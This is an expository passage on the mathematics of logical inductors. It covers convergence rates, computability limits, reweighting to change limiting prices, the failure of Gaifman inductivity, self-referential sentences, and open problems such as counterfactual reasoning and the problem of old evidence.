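Changing finitely many of a logical inductor's prices always leaves it a logical inductor. So for any sentence, any day and any rational price from 0 to 1, some logical inductor assigns that price to that sentence on that day.

### Dates, rates and running time

So no theorem about all logical inductors can give a specific day by which prices become accurate. For any list of theorems and any day, some logical inductor prices the $n$th theorem below 99 cents on some later day $n$. An error bound such as $K/n$, with one constant $K$ for all inductors, also fails, because on any day after day $K$ one can set the price to 0, which makes the error 1 when the bound is below 1.

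A bound with a constant that depends on the inductor is another matter, and traders can sometimes enforce a very fast one. Suppose that the deductive process has revealed $\phi$ by day $s$, and let $q_n$ be its price on day $n$. A trader can buy $2^n$ shares on every day $n$ after $s$, since it needs only about $n$ digits to write down the number $2^n$. It gains $2^n(1-q_n)$ dollars each day and risks nothing, because $\phi$ is true in every plausible world. Its total gain must stay below some bound $B$, so

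$$1-q_n \le \frac{B}{2^n}\qquad\text{for all } n>s.$$

The error therefore shrinks exponentially, but the proof gives no value for $B$, which differs between inductors. The argument also requires the sentence to be settled already. For a list of theorems that the process settles late, the trader has to limit its open shares, and provability induction guarantees only that the errors vanish.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if $\Gamma$ can represent computable functions, no program can calculate for every theorem a bound on how long its price takes to approach 1, even for a single inductor whose program is known. Suppose some program could calculate, for every sentence $\phi$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, a day $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ after which the price of $\phi$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ if $\phi$ is a theorem. Then a computer could decide whether any given $\phi$ is a theorem by running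 two searches side by side, one for a proof of $\phi$ and the other for a whole number $b$ and a day $n$ after $f(\phi,1/b)$ on which $\phi$ costs $1-1/b$ or less.

If $\phi$ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If $\phi$ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. One search therefore always finishes and correctly determines whether $\phi$ is a theorem. No program can decide theoremhood in such a theory, so $f$ is not computable. Adding computing power doesn't help, because the argument applies to every logical inductor, however slow.

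Garrabrant and colleagues say little else about speed. They chose their definitions for clear theorems rather than efficient algorithms. The running time of their own algorithm depends on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers, so it is not fixed. They expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly those prices approach their limits, and they suggest measuring it as an open problem.

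The criterion does imply one lower limit on running time, which is that no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time if $\Gamma$ can represent computable functions. Suppose a program could, and take the sentences $\chi_n$ for that inductor. On day $n$, a fast program could compute the price of $\chi_n$, determine from it whether $\chi_n$ is true, and write down $\chi_n$ if it is true and its negation if it is false. These sentences form an efficiently computable list of theorems, so the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1. This contradicts the fact that on day $n$, $\chi_n$ costs less than 50 cents if it is true and at least 50 cents if it is false.

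Publishing old prices doesn't get around this. For instance, a market that published whichever earlier price list a fast program had finished by day $n$ would run in polynomial time, so some trader would exploit it.

### How far the limits can differ

Logical inductors over the same theory can have different limiting prices for sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves. They can also differ in their prices on finitely many days, since changing those prices doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor.

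Let $\phi$ be an independent sentence whose price in some logical inductor tends to $p$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Choose two positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$, and define new prices by giving weight $c$ to the possibility that $\phi$ is true and weight $d$ to the possibility that it is false:

$$\mathbb{Q}_n(\sigma)=\frac{c\,\mathbb{P}_n(\sigma\wedge\phi)+d\,\mathbb{P}_n(\sigma\wedge\neg\phi)}{c\,\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)+d\,\mathbb{P}_n(\neg\phi)}.$$

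These prices form a logical inductor over the same theory. As in the proof about conditional prices, each trader on the new market is converted into a trader on the original one. When a trader buys one share of $\sigma$ at the new price $q=\mathbb{Q}_n(\sigma)$, the converted trader buys $c$ shares of "$\sigma$ and $\phi$" and $d$ shares of "$\sigma$ and not $\phi$", and sells $cq$ shares of $\phi$ and $dq$ shares of "not $\phi$". By the definition of $q$, the sales bring in what the purchases cost.

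Suppose $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" cost 50 cents each, "$\sigma$ and $\phi$" costs 10 cents, and "$\sigma$ and not $\phi$" costs 30 cents. If $\phi$ has weight 3 and "not $\phi$" has weight 1, the new price of $\sigma$ is $(0.30+0.30)/(1.50+0.50)=0.30$. The converted trader pays 60 cents for its purchases and receives 60 cents for selling 0.9 shares of $\phi$ and 0.3 shares of "not $\phi$".

| $\phi$ | $\sigma$ | Gain from buying $\sigma$ at 30 cents | Gain of the converted trader |
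|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +0.70 | 3 − 0.9 = +2.10 |
| true | false | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| false | true | +0.70 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.70 |
| false | false | −0.30 | −0.30 |

In worlds where $\phi$ is true, the converted trader always gains or loses exactly $c$ times as much as the original one, and in the other worlds $d$ times as much. If the original trader's net worth is bounded below and not above, so is the converted trader's. (The proof must again cap the new prices at 1 and deal with finitely many days on which the denominator may be too small, and the repairs are the same as for conditional prices.)

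The new limiting price of $\phi$ is $cp/(cp+d(1-p))$. If $p = 1/2$, the weights $c = 999$ and $d = 1$ raise the price to 99.9 cents, and swapping them lowers it to 0.1 cents. In general, a suitable choice of weights brings the limit as close as one likes to any number between 0 and 1.

Two logical inductors over PA can disagree forever about whether PA is consistent, with one at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%. A trader with access to both could profit every day by buying from one and selling to the other, but the criterion only covers trading in a single market. The Occam bounds, which keep prices away from 0, also cannot be improved by finding one constant $C$ that works for every inductor. The price of a fixed sentence can be made arbitrarily low by choosing a different inductor, so $C$ must depend on the inductor.

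### Universal claims that are true but unprovable

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of the claim's instances, and eventually all of them. No logical inductor over a theory like PA has this property, called *Gaifman inductivity*, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of a true but unprovable universal claim below 1.

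A trader that pays 50 cents every day for a true but unprovable claim about all natural numbers fails to exploit the market, as it would with any independent sentence, because its plausible losses have no bound. Confirming individual cases doesn't help, because a world in which the only counterexamples are non-standard numbers remains plausible after every confirmation.

A budget removes the trader's losses along with most of its gains. With 1 dollar it can buy two shares, which are worth at most 2 dollars, so it can never be more than 1 dollar ahead. It can't use the dollar again, because the shares never settle and the price doesn't rise.

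The inductor becomes confident that any given finite range of numbers contains no counterexample, just as it becomes confident that there is no short proof of a contradiction. A limiting price of 50 cents for the whole claim therefore means a 50% probability that a counterexample exists and is larger than every ordinary number.

Changing the definition of exploitation, for example by ignoring worlds with non-standard numbers, would not repair this, because the obstacle is computability, and it affects every computable market, exploitable or not. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $\lambda$ that $\Gamma$ proves equivalent to "after every day $m$ there is a later day on which $\lambda$ costs less than 50 cents". Suppose that a computable market has coherent limiting prices, and that the limiting price of a universal claim is 1 whenever the claim is true and all its instances have limiting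 price 1.

- If $\lambda$ is false, then after some day $m$ it always costs at least 50 cents. "On every day after $m$, $\lambda$ costs at least 50 cents" is a true universal claim, and a finite computation confirms each instance, so its limiting price is 1. It contradicts $\lambda$, so the price of $\lambda$ tends to 0. But the price never drops below 50 cents after day $m$.
- If $\lambda$ is true, then for each $m$ a finite computation finds a later day on which $\lambda$ costs less than 50 cents. All instances of $\lambda$ have limiting price 1, so the price of $\lambda$ tends to 1. But it is below 50 cents infinitely often.

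Both cases are impossible, so no such market exists. If we require certainty only about universal claims for which a computer can check each instance in finite time, the second case no longer leads to a contradiction. The first still does, so $\lambda$ is true and has a limiting price of at most 50 cents. The same argument with 1 cent in place of 50 produces a true sentence with a limiting price of at most 1 cent, so a market that is right about the simplest universal claims is still badly wrong about slightly more complicated ones.

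Sawin and Demski's impossibility theorem is stronger because it assumes only non-dogmatism and a very weak form of coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is computable, non-dogmatic and coherent in the limit, so it cannot be Gaifman inductive.

### An inductor's opinion of its own limit

The sentence $\lambda$ also shows a limit of an inductor's self-knowledge. The self-knowledge theorems concern the price on a particular day, which a finite computation eventually reveals. In a logical inductor over PA, $\lambda$ concerns the whole future of its own price. PA can't prove $\lambda$, since the price would then tend to 1 and make it false, and it can't refute $\lambda$, since the price would then tend to 0 and make it true. So PA never settles $\lambda$, and no trader can receive a payout from its being settled.

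The sentence $\lambda$ is false if its limiting price is above 50 cents and true if its limiting price is below 50 cents. Paradox resistance forces the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ toward 50 cents as $n$ grows, but nothing similar holds for $\lambda$. Some logical inductors give $\lambda$ a limiting price close to a dollar although it is false.

To get one, start from any logical inductor over PA and reweight it as above, with $\lambda$ itself in the role of $\phi$ and weights of $2^k$ and 1. The sentence now has to describe the reweighted prices, which depend on the sentence, but the diagonal lemma allows this circularity. Describing the sentence takes a fixed number of bits plus about $2\log_2 k$ bits for $k$, so by the Occam bound the original inductor's limiting price for it is at least some positive constant divided by $k^2$. The weight $2^k$ grows much faster than $k^2$, so a large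 enough $k$ brings the reweighted limiting price arbitrarily close to 1. The sentence is then false, but its reweighted limiting price is still close to 1.

### Patterns that take too long to write down

By provability induction, if a fast program can write the $n$th theorem in a list by day $n$, the price of that theorem on day $n$ tends to 1. Another fast program can then write theorem number $n^3$ by day $n$, so that theorem's price on day $n$ also tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the pairing of theorems with days doesn't matter up to polynomial changes. But there is no such guarantee for theorem number $2^n$, which may take exponentially long to write.

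A program can still turn a slow list of theorems into a fast one by repeating each theorem until the next one is found. Suppose the slow list comes from a program that needs $2^k$ steps to find the $k$th theorem. On day $n$, a second program can run it for $n$ steps and write down the latest theorem found. Provability induction applies to the new list, but it only requires the $k$th theorem's price to be near 1 around day $2^k$, when that theorem first appears.

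This makes the guarantee worthless for some lists. For each $n$, either "the $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$th digit of pi is even" or its negation is a theorem, and a program can list the true ones by computing the digits. If there is no shortcut, the program can't list the true claim until it has computed the digit. The guarantee then ensures only that the inductor believes the claim by the time anyone could have checked it directly. Before that, the theorems on random-looking sequences guarantee at best a price near 50 cents. On the clusters, even a constant price of 50 cents leaves an average error that never converges.

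An inductor that resists traders with more computing time prices some sentences more accurately. The existence proof works for any collection of computable traders that a program can list, so the collection can include every polynomial-time trader along with others that run much longer. The resulting market is still a logical inductor, since no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be any logical inductor, and let the additional traders have enough time to compute its prices. They can then compute the truth values of the paradoxical sentences about $\mathbb{P}$, so the stronger inductor's price for the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 0 or 1 as $n$ grows, while $\mathbb{P}$'s own price stays near 50 cents.

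A logical inductor fails to price its own paradoxical sentences correctly on time, but a stronger inductor can, so no polynomial-time trader can enforce accuracy on those sentences. The stronger inductor has paradoxical sentences of its own, which a still stronger one can price correctly, and there is no strongest one. No logical inductor therefore prices every efficiently computable list of decidable sentences correctly on time.

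Traders also can't use a pattern with a sharp edge, which is why self-trust with an exact threshold fails.

### What the definition leaves out

Besides Gaifman inductivity, four of the seventeen desired properties on the paper's list remain unmet or in doubt. A procedure with these properties would run efficiently in practice, choose what to think about, answer questions with impossible premises, and give a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

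The first two limits concern the amount of computation. The definition of a logical inductor requires that some program produce the prices but doesn't mention how much computation that program uses. Two programs with identical prices count equally, even if one takes a billion times as long. Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. A reasoner that met this demand would spend just enough effort on a question to make the right decision clear.

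The criterion does not help someone who needs the output of one program by day 100, because a logical inductor can assign any price to a claim about that output on that day. But the inductor must eventually be accurate on every list of theorems that a fast program can write, whether or not anyone cares about them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as purely inductive and say that it does not address the problem of deciding what to think about.

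"Logical Induction" calls the last two demands interesting but unclear cases. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, for instance that some elliptic curves would not be modular, although in logic everything follows from the denial of a theorem. Such reasoning matters for decisions, because a deterministic program weighing its options has to ask what would happen if it did something it provably won't do.

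Traders have almost no way to constrain conditional prices when the condition is false, even though such prices seem suited to these questions. Let $\psi$ be a sentence that $\Gamma$ refutes, and suppose that it costs a tenth of a cent shortly before the refutation appears. If "$\phi$ and $\psi$" costs 0.09 cents, the conditional price of $\phi$ is 90 cents, and if it costs 0.01 cents, the conditional price is 10 cents. The market prices in the two cases differ by only 0.08 cents, and most of the theorems allow errors of that size on any given day. After the refutation, a conditional share is worth nothing in every plausible world, whatever it cost, so neither price loses money. An inductor may well have sensible conditional prices before it knows that the condition is false, because it still treats the condition as possible, but the criterion doesn't require it to keep them afterward.

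The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in 1980. Astronomers had long known of a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory of gravity could not explain. When general relativity explained the shift, they counted this as strong evidence for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would have taken the shift into account for every possible theory from the start, so it would have had nothing left to learn from it. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that a theory of reasoners who are not logically omniscient might solve the problem.

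A logical inductor can raise its price for a theory when it discovers a logical connection between the theory and old evidence. The most natural connection is that the theory implies the evidence, but discovering this does not raise the price. Suppose the theory $T$ is priced at 10 cents and the old evidence $E$ at 99.9 cents. In plausible worlds, "$T$ implies $E$" is a material conditional, which is true whenever $E$ is true, so coherent prices already put it at 99.9 cents or more. Conditioning on it leaves the price of $T$ between 9.9 and 10.1 cents.

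The new information has to be a different kind of sentence, such as "solving the equations of $T$ for Mercury gives the observed orbit". This is a claim about a long computation, and its price can be well below 1 before anyone has done the computation. A logical inductor can price $T$ higher given this sentence than without it, which would match astronomers' increased confidence in general relativity. No theorem guarantees this increase. A trader could enforce it only by betting on many theories with such a record and profiting when they turned out to be true, which would require the deductive process to settle enough of them.
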